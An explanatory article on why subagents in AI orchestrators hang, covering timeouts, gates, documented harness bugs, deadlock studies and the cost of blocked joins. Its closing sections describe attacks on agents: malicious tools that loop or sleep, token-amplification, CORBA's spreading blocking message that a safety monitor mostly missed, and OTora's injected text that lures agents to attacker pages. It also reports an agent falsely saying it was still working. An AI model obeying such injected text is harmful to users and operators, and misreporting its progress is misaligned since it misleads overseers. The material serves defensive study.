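# When a subagent hangs or never returns: waiting, timeouts and safe fallbacks in AI orchestrators

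## What does it mean for a subagent to hang?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools. It runs a search or a command, reads the output and picks the next step, repeating this until it has an answer. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Developers often split a large job among several agents. An orchestrator, which can be an agent or a program, hands out parts of the job and combines the results. Each agent it starts for one part is a subagent. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both programming assistants, can work this way.

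A subagent hangs when it has not returned a result or reported a failure, and won't do either without intervention. The term comes from computing, where a program hangs when it stops responding. Hangs are a particular problem for an orchestrator, which needs the subagent's result to take its own next step.

Suppose a software company has automated its releases. For each new version, an orchestrator starts three subagents: one runs the tests, one reviews the changed code for security weaknesses, and one writes the release notes. The orchestrator publishes the version when all three have reported. This time, the tests pass and the notes arrive, but the security reviewer never returns. This kind of arrangement is ordinary. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a page of concepts for Codex users, includes a sample prompt that has Codex start one subagent each for security risks, gaps in the tests, and maintainability,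 then wait for all three before it summarizes.

### How delegation works

To delegate a task, the orchestrator writes it out, and the surrounding software starts a new agent with that text as its instructions. In Anthropic's developer toolkit, this text is the only content the orchestrator itself passes to the subagent, according to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*. The subagent also gets its own standing instructions, its tools and usually the project's instruction files, but not the orchestrator's conversation or the results of earlier tool calls. (Claude Code has an exception, the fork, which copies the whole conversation.) So if the release orchestrator has learned that this version changes the login page, the security reviewer will find out only if the orchestrator includes that in the task or the reviewer comes across it in the code.

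The subagent then runs its own loop. The software sends the instructions to the model, and the model requests a tool, for example to open a file. The software opens the file and sends the contents back to the model, which may request another file, a search or a command. A review of a large change can take dozens of these rounds. The loop normally ends when the model replies without requesting another tool.

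Only this final message goes back to the orchestrator. Everything before it, including files and false starts, stays with the subagent. Developers want it this way because a model's working memory is limited, and the orchestrator's would otherwise fill up with material it never needs again. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* compares subagents to browser tabs, which let a person follow a side question without losing the main page.

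If a subagent returns only its last message, the orchestrator receives nothing until that message arrives. It can't tell from what has been returned whether a security reviewer has worked through forty files or got stuck on the second. The user may be better able to tell, because Claude Code and Codex both let users open a running subagent and look at its work.

### Blocking and background calls

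An orchestrator can start a subagent with a blocking call or a background call. A blocking call makes the orchestrator wait for the answer before doing anything else. If it uses a background call, it gets an immediate acknowledgement, continues with other work, and receives the answer later.

Blocking is the simpler design. In the research system that Anthropic described in 2025, the lead agent started a set of subagents and waited for all of them to finish before continuing. The engineers wrote that this made coordination easier, but that the lead agent could not steer its subagents while it waited and one unfinished search could block the entire system. Codex also waits for all the requested results before giving one combined answer, according to OpenAI's setup guide, *Subagents*. Blocking calls also occur between agents from different makers, which can exchange messages through the Agent2Agent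 protocol. In Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, the protocol's basic operation for sending a message blocks until the task is complete, unless the caller requests a long-running operation.

Claude Code now starts subagents in the background by default. The orchestrator's call returns immediately with the status "async_launched", and the subagent's report follows in a later turn. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes this report as a completion notification. A blocking call returns only when the subagent finishes, with the status "completed". A user who tires of waiting on a blocking call in the terminal can press a key to move the subagent to the background.

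The caller may also have to check whether the task has finished. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, has an extension for tools that take a long time. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server that runs the tool returns an identifier, and the client polls, requesting the status at intervals until the task ends. The page gives practical reasons for avoiding a blocking call, which would keep the connection open until the tool finished. Many clients and network intermediaries cut off a connection that stays open for more than a few seconds, and a client that crashes can resume polling later with the same identifier.

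A background call postpones the wait and may shorten it, but does not always remove it. The release orchestrator can draft an announcement in the meantime, but it cannot publish until it has the security report. It therefore eventually reaches a join, a point where it needs several results before it can continue. Anthropic describes the same limit in its own product, where Claude waits when its next action needs the report.

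Background calls can also make a hang harder to notice. A hung blocking call stops everything, so somebody will probably notice, but when a background subagent hangs, the orchestrator carries on and it is easy to miss that no notification has arrived. Claude Code users who ask about a background subagent before its notification arrives are told that it is still running. If a security reviewer subagent has hung, they could get that same answer all night.

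### How a delegated task can end, or fail to end

| Outcome | What happens to the security review | Is it a hang? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete result | The reviewer lists two weaknesses, or reports that it found none | No |
| Partial result | The reviewer covers half of the changed files and returns what it has | No |
| Reported error | An error message arrives in place of the review | No |
| Silence | No message of any kind arrives | Yes, if none ever will |
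| Endless activity | The reviewer searches again and again for a file that does not exist | Yes |
| Waiting for an answer | The reviewer needs permission to run a scanner, and nobody responds | Yes, until somebody responds |

In the 2026 version of MCP tasks, a task counts as "completed" even when the tool call inside it returned an error, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The orchestrator can stop waiting once it sees this status, but it has to read the result to find out whether the work succeeded.

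Partial results typically come from a limit or an interruption. Developers can cap the number of turns a Claude Code subagent may take. A subagent that reaches the cap returns its output, which versions 2.1.246 and later mark as partial. Without that mark, half a security review could be mistaken for a complete one. If a rate limit or server fault cuts off a subagent during a blocking call after it has written some text, Claude Code returns that text with a note that the task is unfinished.

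A reported error may mean that the subagent reached a usage limit or that its model is unavailable. An agent may also decline the task, which Agent2Agent represents with a separate state, "rejected". None of these outcomes gives the orchestrator the review it requested, but each one ends the wait.

A silent subagent is hard to classify because it may only be slow. A review that takes forty minutes and a review that will never finish look alike for the first forty minutes. Whether a subagent has hung depends on what it will do later, which the orchestrator cannot observe. Somebody therefore has to decide how long a subagent may be silent before the system treats it as hung, and that decision will sometimes be wrong.

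One kind of hang is endless activity, in which the subagent keeps working but never finishes. Anthropic lists "scouring the web endlessly for nonexistent sources" among the faults of its early research agents. Such an agent keeps making model and tool calls, and each may succeed, so anyone who checks only for activity will conclude that it is healthy.

A blocked subagent cannot continue until someone or something else responds, most often a person whose permission it needs. It meets the definition of a hang from the moment it sends its request, because it has returned nothing and cannot proceed unaided, though it would also be reasonable to call the task paused. The protocols distinguish this state from both working and failing. MCP has an "input_required" status, and A2A Project's *Life of a Task* lists "input-required" and "auth-required" as interrupted states, separate from the terminal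 states in which a task is over. Unlike the other hangs, this one is known to need only a reply, but the request has to reach someone first. Claude Code shows a background subagent's permission request in the user's main session, with the subagent's name, which works if the user is there.

Neither MCP nor Agent2Agent has a status for a hang. An MCP task can be "working", "input_required", "completed", "failed" or "cancelled", and a stuck task will most likely keep showing "working". Google Cloud defines the corresponding Agent2Agent state as one in which a task is "actively being processed", which is not true of a task that has silently stopped. This gap is hard to avoid, because a component that could detect its own hang could report a failure, and then it would no longer be hanging. Something outside the subagent therefore has to determine that it has hung, usually from how much time has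 passed.

### Why a reported error is easier to handle than silence

When an error occurs, the orchestrator receives a signal it can act on at a definite moment, usually with a reason for the failure. If the reviewer has hit a usage limit, the orchestrator can try again when the limit resets; if the reviewer lacks a permission, a person can grant it. Sometimes the error report also includes unfinished work. When an API error (a failure in the service that runs the model) ends a background subagent in Claude Code, the orchestrator's notification identifies the error and includes the subagent's last output. The user can then have Claude retry the task or resume the subagent where it stopped.

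Silence provides none of this. A program that has made a blocking call does not reach its next line until the call returns, so even a well-written error handler will not run. If the program has set a limit on the wait, the handler does run eventually, but the only information available to it is that a certain amount of time has passed. The reviewer may have stopped running before it opened a file, it may be writing its last sentence, or its report may have been lost on the way back. These possibilities call for different responses, and the orchestrator cannot tell which one has occurred.

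For this reason, designers try to turn silence into errors where they can. Codex has an experimental feature that starts one subagent for every row of a spreadsheet and requires each to report exactly once. If a subagent exits without reporting, Codex enters an error in that row. For subagents that never exit, the feature has a time limit, by default 1,800 seconds each. Codex treats permissions similarly. In a run where it cannot show a new approval request to anyone, the action fails and the error goes back to the parent, so the subagent isn't left waiting.

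### Limits, substitutes and gates

A timeout limits how long something may take. A total timeout covers a subtask from start to finish, while an idle timeout covers only the time without any sign of activity. A deadline is a fixed time that the orchestrator passes down to every subtask. After that time, the result is no longer needed. A fallback is whatever the orchestrator does or assumes in place of a result that did not arrive.

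A gate is a check or approval that must give an answer before an action may proceed. If no answer comes, a fail-open gate lets the action go ahead and a fail-closed gate stops it.

In the release example, the security review and the tests are gates. The release notes probably aren't, since most companies could publish a version a day before its notes. If the subagent writing the notes had hung, the orchestrator could have fallen back on a plain list of changes with little harm.

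In this case, though, the security reviewer has hung, and the orchestrator has two obvious options. It can wait, but then there is no release. That is a nuisance if the new version only rearranges a menu, but much worse if it fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, because customers stay exposed for as long as the orchestrator waits. Or it can stop waiting and assume that the reviewer had "no findings", in which case the release goes out on time with code that nobody has reviewed. This can happen without anyone choosing it. If the orchestrator collects weaknesses in a list and publishes when the list is empty, it will publish whether the reviewer found nothing or never returned.

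## Why do subagents fail to return?

The security reviewer in the release example is a model with ordinary software around it, which developers call the harness. A hang can begin in either, and in many documented cases the model was working correctly.

### A lost error

In May 2026, a user of opencode, an open-source programming assistant, had an orchestrator delegate a task to a subagent that ran on a free model. The call to the model failed after about 110 milliseconds. According to the user's report (opencode issue 29952), the harness logged the error but didn't end the subagent's session or pass the error on. The orchestrator had made a blocking call and was still waiting more than six minutes later, when the user cancelled the run.

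This failure was easy to detect. The harness had an error message within the first second and could have sent it to the orchestrator, which could then have handled it as an ordinary error. The wait could also have lasted longer than six minutes, since that was only when the user stopped watching.

### A stalled connection

A model's reply usually arrives in pieces, over a connection that stays open while the model writes. The harness gets an error if the server closes the connection early, but if the pieces stop arriving while the connection stays open, it gets no error and keeps waiting for the next piece.

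Another opencode user found a subagent in this state. It had finished eight tool calls within 12 seconds of receiving its task. Two seconds later it began another step, but the model never replied. The spinner kept turning for over an hour. When the user interrupted and resumed the session, a new subagent stalled as well. The user then read opencode's code and concluded that the five-minute limit in its configuration notes did not exist in practice, because the program applied a limit only if the user had set one.

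A subagent can also hang because a tool it calls stalls. Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code describe calls to remote tools that blocked indefinitely when no response came. The company fixed this by ending such calls with an error after five minutes. Local tools can stall too. *Subagent in Plans mode hangs when running find command*, a post on the user forum of the code editor Cursor, describes a subagent that got stuck on a routine file search.

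*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces a hang in Codex to the cleanup after a timeout. A command started a second process and then ran past its time limit. The timeout fired on schedule and the harness killed the main process, but the second one survived and kept the command's output channel open. The harness was waiting for that channel to close, so the agent stayed in its "working" state.

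### A lost handoff

Sometimes a subagent finishes but its result doesn't reach the main agent. In *I think Cursor is having issues seeing results from Subagent reviews* (June 2026), tee-em described two subagents that had reviewed code in the background. Cursor's interface showed both as finished, but the main agent kept waiting for them. The user got the main agent to continue by opening each report and pasting it into the main conversation.

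Cursor's staff confirmed a related fault in the thread *Subagent (Bugbot) completes but result returns "connection was interrupted"*. Bugbot, Cursor's code reviewer, finished a small review within seconds and saved a complete answer to disk, but the orchestrator received only a connection error. The staff member located the failure in the return channel. It affected both Bugbot and the security reviewer, in blocking and background calls. This was not a hang, because the orchestrator received an error, but the message unhelpfully recommended starting a new review, which would have failed in the same way.

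*Codex CLI Subagent Gotchas* (2026), a blogger's digest of bug reports, lists a similar failure in a test version of Codex and suggests having the subagent write its result to a file that the orchestrator reads. If the return channel fails, the orchestrator can then recover whatever the subagent wrote, but it still needs a way to know when the file is complete.

A handoff can also fail at the receiving end. Trellis, a toolkit that adds instructions and workflows to programming assistants, documents a case in which two research subagents finished and saved their findings. The orchestrator received both completion notifications, then called the waiting tool again instead of reading the files. Its instructions told it always to wait until every subagent had reached a final status, a rule that Trellis's developers judged ambiguous. The software had delivered everything it should have, so the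 fault lay with the model or its instructions, though to the user it looked like any other hang.

### A request for approval that nobody sees

A subagent that requests approval will keep waiting if the request appears in a window that nobody has open, or if the interface can't display it, even when the model, tools and network are all working. The command-line version of OpenAI's Codex shows a subagent's approval request on top of the main conversation, labelled with the thread it came from.

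In the nearest published case, a whole program hung rather than a subagent. Anthropic fixed a bug that made Claude Code's update command hang when a user ran it through Remote Control, a feature for operating a session from another device. The hang occurred when the program would normally have opened with a trust dialog, which asks the user to confirm that a folder is safe to work in. Presumably the program was waiting for an answer to a question it could not display. Users may seldom report subagents hanging this way because whoever finds the request can end the hang by answering it.

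Approval does not guarantee progress either. *Bug Report: Agent Task Stuck After Approval*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a command that never completed after the user approved it. A second task stayed "pending", and the user could neither stop it nor see what it was doing. A later section covers what an orchestrator should do when an approval never comes, which is a question of safety.

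### Two agents waiting for each other

In a deadlock, two or more parties each wait for something that only another of them can provide. *The Agent That Deadlocked Waiting on Another Agent*, a blog post, gives an invented but plausible example. A researcher agent asks a retrieval agent for a document. The retrieval agent needs the query clarified before it can search, but the researcher won't respond until it has the document.

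A deadlock can occur only when four conditions hold at once, often called the Coffman conditions. A designer can therefore prevent deadlock by removing any one of them.

| Condition | Meaning | Do agents meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual exclusion | Only one party can use a resource at a time | Yes, for a locked file or a service that accepts one caller. A reply fits more loosely: only one particular agent can give it |
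| Hold and wait | A party keeps what it has while it waits for more | Yes. An agent in a blocking call keeps its locks, its place among the running agents and its own unfinished answer |
| No preemption | Nobody can take a resource away from its holder | Yes, unless a timeout or a user can cancel the wait |
| Circular wait | The parties wait for one another in a ring | Only if the design lets an agent wait for its own orchestrator or for its peers |

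The first three conditions are easy to meet, so whether agents deadlock usually depends on whether a ring of waiting agents can form. Plain delegation can't create one, because the release orchestrator waits for the security reviewer and the reviewer waits for nobody above it. A ring can form if the reviewer is allowed to ask the orchestrator a question partway through the review. If the orchestrator has made a blocking call, it can't answer until it receives the review, and the reviewer can't finish the review until it gets an answer.

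Cursor may have had a circular wait of this kind. In *Subagent is stuck immediately in Stopped state*, a thread Alan started in 2026, another user described a background subagent that was still creating new files, but whose result never reached the orchestrator. The user suspected that Cursor sends the completion notice only after the orchestrator's turn ends, while the turn cannot end until the notice arrives. Cursor's staff acknowledged that some orchestrators wait forever, mostly with background subagents, and advised users to run subagents in the foreground. They did not say whether the user's explanation was right.

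Codex's developers confirmed a circular wait in their own code and fixed it in a change titled *fix: tui freeze when sub-agents are present*. A server inside the program was waiting for several listeners while they waited for the server, with no model involved. After a session with a subagent, Codex took five seconds to exit.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested whether models can avoid deadlock when they already depend on one another in a ring. It used Edsger Dijkstra's 1965 Dining Philosophers problem, in which five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at once, nobody can eat. Five copies of one model played the philosophers, with up to 30 steps per run. When all five acted at once and could not communicate, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25 percent of runs and Gemini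 2.5 Flash in 90 percent. Players that chose their moves at random deadlocked in 13 percent.

Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in none of 20 runs when the experimenters told even-numbered philosophers to reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered ones for the left, which prevents a circle of philosophers each waiting for the next. Three rounds of messages before each move also eliminated deadlock. With a single round, 87 percent of runs deadlocked, about the same as without messages.

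The benchmark behind these rates counts a run as deadlocked if it reaches the step limit, or as soon as every fork is taken and no philosopher has two, even though a player could still put a fork down. Claude Opus 4.5 "deadlocked" in 60 percent of runs even when the players took turns, largely because they kept choosing to wait. Each rate is based on 20 or 30 runs. The experiment is good evidence that models can fail to escape a circular wait that a one-paragraph rule would have prevented, but it doesn't measure how often these waits occur in products such as Cursor or Codex.

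### Exhausted limits

Products limit how many subagents can exist at once. Codex allows six open threads by default. OpenAI's API for multi-agent runs allows three active subagents by default, including any that other subagents have started.

Limits like these restrain runaway delegation, but subagents that have already finished can still count toward them. In *Sub Agent Limit Bug*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a user could start only two subagents before Codex returned the error "agent thread limit reached". Twelve hours later the user could still start only two, and restarting the editor brought the number back to six. Other users suspected that Codex was not closing the threads of finished subagents. One hit the limit even after Codex reported that the older subagents were gone. A user later reported that an update seemed to have fixed the problem.

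The orchestrator can act on an error of this kind, for example by closing old threads. *Codex CLI Subagent Gotchas* describes a worse outcome in Codex issue 14866, where new subagents stayed at "awaiting instruction". The session's log held 62 commands to start a subagent and only 15 to close one. The digest names the thread limit as one cause among several. Another was a Linux limit on how many files a program may watch, which Codex misreported as "not found".

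A limit on how many subagents can run at once can itself cause a deadlock. Suppose the limit is six, and six running subagents are each waiting for a free place to start a helper. None can finish, so no place becomes free. Codex's defaults prevent this by not letting subagents start subagents of their own. A developer who permits deeper nesting should make requests over the limit fail immediately instead of queueing them.

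### Loops and endless retries

Harnesses commonly retry a failed call, which makes sense when the fault is temporary. The opencode user with the stalled connection noticed that the program set no limit on some retries. The wait between attempts grew from two seconds to thirty, and the attempts then continued for as long as the program classified the error as temporary. If the program misclassifies a permanent error as temporary, it keeps retrying and the subagent never returns.

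Models can also cause loops. Chen and colleagues describe a case from Google's Gemini CLI in which a user asked for an edit to a file. The model had to quote the passage to be replaced, but its quotation didn't match the file. The tool reported no match, so the model read the file again and made the same mistake. This repeated until it reached a step limit or the user closed the session. Anthropic fixed a fault in Claude Code that let the model keep submitting its structured answer after the first submission had succeeded.

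Delegation can also cause a loop in which subagents start more subagents. In Codex issue 13491, an orchestrator started a subagent with a copy of the whole conversation and a note that the next message would be the subagent's task. The subagent ignored the note, treated the orchestrator's plan as its own, and began starting more subagents. An orchestrator in that position is left waiting while its subagent delegates work instead of doing its assigned task.

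In Codex issue 10828, the agent wrote that it was continuing and would return results only once complete, but its turn had already ended and it did no further work. If a subagent did this, its orchestrator would receive a final message on time. An orchestrator that relied on that message would then wait for a second one that could never come.

### Is the software at fault, or the model?

Chen and colleagues read 3,037 reports from Codex, Gemini CLI and the agent frameworks LangChain and CrewAI, and found 255 bugs in which a particular model response triggers a failure in the harness. Nine of these bugs were hangs. In five of the nine, including the Codex command with the surviving process, the model had taken a valid action that the harness could not coordinate, stop or recover from.

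Retry loops were more common, with 33 cases, and the model played a larger part in them. In 19 of them, the trouble began when the model called a tool with a value that was in an unexpected form or that the harness mishandled. The result also depended partly on the harness. LangChain usually crashed, while Gemini CLI often returned the error to the model so that it could try again, and 13 of Gemini CLI's 29 cases became loops. Allowing retries is reasonable, since many second attempts presumably succeed, but the number of attempts needs a limit.

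The distinction matters for repairs, and users and developers do not always agree on it. In response to issue 10828, a user asked for Codex to announce whenever a run stops unexpectedly. A developer replied that little could be done except improve the model through training. The user's proposal seems better for an orchestrator, which needs a signal that a run has stopped, whatever the reason.

### How common are hangs?

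User reports show that a fault exists, but they are a poor guide to how often it occurs, partly because people who have no trouble don't write in, and partly because some reported hangs are only display faults. In *Subagent panel stuck on "Starting up"; Stop All does nothing*, three Cursor subagents had returned their results and the orchestrator had moved on, but the panel still showed them as starting up for hours. In *CLI: GPT-5.6 Sol starts tons of tasks, and they never finish*, Cursor's staff said that the subagents had most likely finished, and that the entries in the task list were left over from interrupted calls.

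The best-known study of failures in multi-agent systems, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025), has no category for hangs. It derived 14 types of failure from 150 traces, which are records of what the agents in a run wrote and did. The types fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. The larger published dataset, *MAD*, has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, each labelled yes or no for every type. *The Agent That Deadlocked Waiting on Another Agent* reports that about 42 percent of failures were design flaws, 37 percent were misalignment between agents, and 21 percent were poor checking.

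None of the 14 types is a subagent that never returns, but two come close: repeating steps and failing to recognize when to stop. Repetition is among the most frequent types, at roughly one in six according to the same blog post, but it is a weak sign of a hang. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the categories to its own agents and found that those using Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71 percent of failed runs and 59 percent of successful ones.

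The design of the study may explain the gap. A trace shows what agents wrote, and a result that disappears between two programs leaves little text. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the systems Cemri and colleagues examined also shared an orchestrator and a workspace, so they are less informative about agents on separate machines. The sample of 150 traces is also small for finding rare failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs under 26 detailed labels. Random samples of 50 runs contained about 81 percent of those labels on average, and samples of 200 contained about 92 percent.

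Two studies from 2026 count hangs. Chen and colleagues found nine among 255 bugs (3.5 percent), all in Codex or Gemini CLI, along with 33 retry loops (13 percent). Their study excluded faults that don't depend on what the model wrote, such as network and streaming problems, so it would not count a stalled connection like opencode's. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) looked at faults in the frameworks' own code, regardless of the model's abilities. Of 409 bugs that developers had fixed in five frameworks, nine (2.2 percent) made the software slow or unresponsive, while 54 percent caused a crash or an error. Counting only fixed bugs probably favours crashes, because they leave an error message for developers to work from.

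Both percentages are shares of bug reports. They don't measure how likely a given subagent is to hang, because a single bug may affect one run or many thousands. Estimating that likelihood would require counting, in a product's own logs, how many subagents started and how many returned.

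## What does one stuck subagent cost the rest of the system?

In the release example, one hung subagent out of three held up the whole release. A local fault had become a denial of availability, meaning the system could no longer do its work in time. When an attacker causes this, engineers usually call it denial of service.

### The chance that a join blocks

Suppose each subagent hangs with probability p, and that one subagent's hanging has no bearing on whether another hangs. Each subagent then returns with probability 1 − p. A join of N subagents completes only if all N return, which happens with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one hangs and blocks the join is therefore:

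1 − (1 − p)^N

If each subagent has a 1% chance of never returning (p = 1%) and the orchestrator needs 20 of them (N = 20), the chance that all of them return is 0.99^20, or about 0.818. The join therefore blocks about 18.2% of the time, which is nearly one job in five.

| Subagents in the join | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40.1% |
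| 20 | 2.0% | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% | 92.3% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 99.4% |

These values of p are only illustrations, because the published bug counts don't give the rate at which subagents hang. When N × p is small, it is a good estimate of the chance that the join blocks, so three subagents that each hang on 1 percent of tasks would block about 3 percent of jobs. To keep a join of 20 from blocking more than once in 100 jobs, each subagent could hang only about once in 2,000 tasks.

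If a job needs every result, its chance of blocking doesn't depend on how the subagents are grouped. Five rounds of four subagents block as often as one round of 20. The same formula applies to lateness. If 1 percent of subagents take more than an hour, so will 18.2 percent of joins that wait for 20 subagents. The formula doesn't apply when an orchestrator can proceed with fewer than N results, which a later section covers.

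### When subagents hang together

Subagents often don't fail independently. An orchestrator's subagents usually run in the same harness and send requests to the same model provider, so a single outage or bug can stop many of them at once.

In the extreme case of a shared cause, either all 20 subagents hang or none do. If each still hangs 1 percent of the time, the join blocks 1 percent of the time, rather than the 18.2 percent for independent hangs. For a given hang rate, shared causes therefore make blocked joins rarer but harder to repair. When hangs are independent, 91 percent of blocked joins of 20 are missing just one result, which a single replacement subagent will probably supply. When an outage stops all 20, the orchestrator has no results, and any replacements will also hang until the outage ends.

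Most systems probably fall between these extremes. Suppose no subagents hang on nine days out of ten, but on the tenth the model provider is overloaded and 10 percent of them hang. The average hang rate is still 1 percent. Over the ten days, 8.8 percent of joins that wait on 20 subagents block, about half the figure for independent hangs. But they all block on the bad day, when 88 percent of joins do, so a developer who tested the system on a good day would have seen no hangs.

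If each of N subagents hangs with probability p, the chance that a join blocks is between p and N × p, whether or not the hangs are correlated. For 20 subagents that each hang 1 percent of the time, the range is 1 to 20 percent.

### Anthropic's research system

In 2025, the lead agent in Anthropic's research system waited for every subagent in a set, so one hung subagent would block the whole set. The lead agent usually started three to five subagents at a time, though complex questions could require more than ten. If 1 percent of subagents had hung, 3 to 5 percent of the usual sets would have blocked, as would about 10 percent of sets of ten. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query, and about 40 percent of those runs would have blocked at the same rate. Anthropic did not publish a hang rate, so we can't say how often this happened.

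Running subagents and tool calls in parallel cut research time by up to 90 percent for complex queries. Waiting for the whole set of subagents to finish was a separate choice. The engineers expected that letting agents work concurrently without that wait would eventually be worth the added complexity, but warned that it would be harder to combine results, keep the agents' information consistent and handle errors that spread between them.

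The post still described this waiting as current in June 2026, but companies seldom rewrite old engineering posts, so this is weak evidence of how the research system works now. Claude Code, a separate product, now runs subagents in the background by default, but the join calculation still applies whenever the next step needs every report.

### Lost slots

A hung subagent can also affect jobs that do not need its result, because it keeps its slot (its place under the limit on running subagents) until something ends it.

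If a system has six slots, which is Codex's default, and no timeout, and 1 percent of its tasks hang, it loses an average of one slot for every 100 tasks it starts. It loses all six after an average of 600 tasks, but the number varies widely. About one such system in twelve would lose all six within 300 tasks, while one in fifteen would still have a working slot after 1,000.

The system slows down long before it stops. If a task normally takes ten minutes and there is always work waiting, the first slot is lost after a little under three hours, on average. Each later loss takes longer because fewer slots are starting tasks. The last slot takes almost 17 hours to start the final 100 tasks, and all six are gone after about 41 hours. No new subagent can start after that.

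This gradual decline can be hard to diagnose. Restarting the program usually frees the slots, so a developer who restarts it every evening may notice only that afternoons are slow.

With a time limit, the loss of each slot is temporary. If the orchestrator ends each hung subagent after an hour and recovers its slot, the average task occupies a slot for 10.5 minutes instead of 10. That reduces the system's capacity by about 5 percent, and the reduction does not grow over time.

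### Locks, connections and money

A hung subagent can hold other resources besides its slot. If it locked a file before it stalled, every other subagent that needs the file has to wait, including those working for a different orchestrator. If it opened a database connection, that connection still counts toward the database's limit. These resources run out as slots do, but developers may not be counting them. In the release example, a security reviewer that hung while holding a lock on the code repository could also block the next release, even if that release contained an urgent fix.

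How much a hung subagent adds to the bill depends on how it hangs. Model providers charge by the token, a short piece of text. A subagent silently waiting for a network reply uses no tokens, but one that keeps working without ever finishing uses more every minute. Multi-agent systems are already expensive in normal operation, using about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats in Anthropic's data.

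When one subagent in a join of 20 hangs, the company has also paid for 19 reports that it can't yet use. If the orchestrator can only discard them and run the whole group again, it will start an average of 24.4 subagents per completed job, 22 percent more than the 20 required. If it keeps the 19 reports and replaces only the missing one, the extra cost is about 1 percent. Anthropic found restarts from the beginning expensive and frustrating for users, so it built its system to let agents resume from where an error occurred.

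### Attacks through tools

So far, p has covered only accidental failures. An attacker can raise it, and needs to stop only one subagent to hold up a join of 20. *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey of agent security, points out that the agent that distributes the tasks is an even better target. If an attacker overloads that agent while the others are waiting for it, the whole network's output falls to zero. The survey argues that this could paralyze a large network with very little effort, but it bases this on how these systems work, not on a measurement.

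One route is through the tools that agents use. *MalTool* (2026) describes malicious tools that loop forever, retry excessively or sleep while the agent waits for a reply. It classifies this as denial of service even if the tool eventually returns a valid answer, because the delay alone can make the system unusable. Other tools in the study use up the agent's processor time or encrypt the files that hold its memory. If all 20 subagents depend on one malicious tool, its maker can stop them all at once, so the tool is a shared cause of failure, like an outage.

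A malicious tool can also keep an agent busy. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) presents an attack that draws an agent into a long chain of tool calls. The agent still completes its task correctly, but at a much higher cost. In tests on six models, filters and monitors rarely flagged the attack, presumably because they were designed to detect wrong answers or suspicious behaviour.

TianPan.co's blog post *Token Amplification* (2026) reports results from research on this type of attack. Some queries used more than 60,000 tokens, and the cost on some models rose as much as 658-fold. The attack also filled between 35 and 74 percent of the memory that the model's server uses for requests in progress, compared with less than 1 percent normally. This cut performance for other customers on the same server by roughly half. Those customers would have had no connection to the orchestrator under attack and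 no way of knowing why their agents had slowed down.

### CORBA, an attack that spreads between agents

*CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies an attack that spreads between agents. The attacker sends a message to one agent, which then keeps repeating a useless response and passes the message to its neighbours. They do the same, until the message has reached every agent connected to the first. An agent counts as "blocked" in the study once it produces only this response. Unlike a subagent that needs permission, a blocked agent is not waiting for anyone, and its condition is closer to endless activity.

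The researchers built groups of agents with AutoGen and Camel, two open-source frameworks. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers ran ten trials per setting, starting the attack at a randomly chosen agent each time. They mainly measured the percentage of agents that became blocked, but also counted how many turns the attack took to reach its peak. They compared the results with an older attack that tries to spread a loop in a similar way.

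They then varied which agents could exchange messages. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Shape of the group | Agents blocked by CORBA | Agents blocked by the older attack | Turns until CORBA's peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | 78–88% | 43–45% | 5.5–6.7 |
| Ring | 85–98% | 47–57% | 4.4–5.5 |
| Tree | 57–92% | 37–52% | 4.9–7.6 |
| Star | 92–98% | 72–82% | 3.7–4.4 |
| Random | 67–75% | 32–57% | 5.8–6.3 |

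The star is the shape closest to an orchestrator with subagents, because one central agent exchanges messages with all the others. It was the most vulnerable shape for three of the four models, and the attack peaked fastest there for all four. This is probably because a message from any outer agent needs only two steps to reach everyone, one to the centre and one back out.

The results were less consistent when every agent could see every message. In groups of ten, CORBA blocked more agents than the older attack in six of eight combinations of framework and model. But with five GPT-3.5 Turbo agents in AutoGen, CORBA blocked 22 percent of them and the older attack blocked 74 percent. Ten trials are too few to establish small differences, but this difference is large, and it contradicts the paper's general claim that CORBA is the stronger attack.

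These percentages are a poor guide to what would happen in a current product. All four models are old, and newer ones may or may not resist the attack better. The agents in the experiment also talked to one another freely. To spread in Claude Code, the attack would have to get into a subagent's final message and then persuade the orchestrator to copy it into new tasks, which the researchers didn't test.

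Zhou and colleagues did test whether existing safety checks would notice the attack. A monitor based on GPT-4o read the agents' messages and rated how dangerous they were, but it intercepted fewer than a quarter of the attacks. This is less surprising given that its instructions were to look for violence, pornography and other safety hazards, and a dull message repeated many times contains none of these. A program that looked for repetition would probably do better, but the researchers did not try one.

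An agent blocked in this way keeps answering, so an idle timeout would restart with every useless reply and never end the task.

### OTora, an attack that slows agents down

In *OTora*, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) slowed single agents with a two-stage attack that did not stop them or change their answers. First, the attacker puts a short piece of text in the agent's instructions, or in a page or email that it reads while working, to lead it to a web page the attacker controls. That page then gives the agent a demanding problem, along with guidance that makes it reason at length in every later step. The agent eventually returns to its original task and completes it.

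An automated search refines both texts. Against a shopping agent using GPT-3.5 Turbo, the search for the first text cost just under $10. The search for the second took about 30 minutes and 900 trial runs of the agent.

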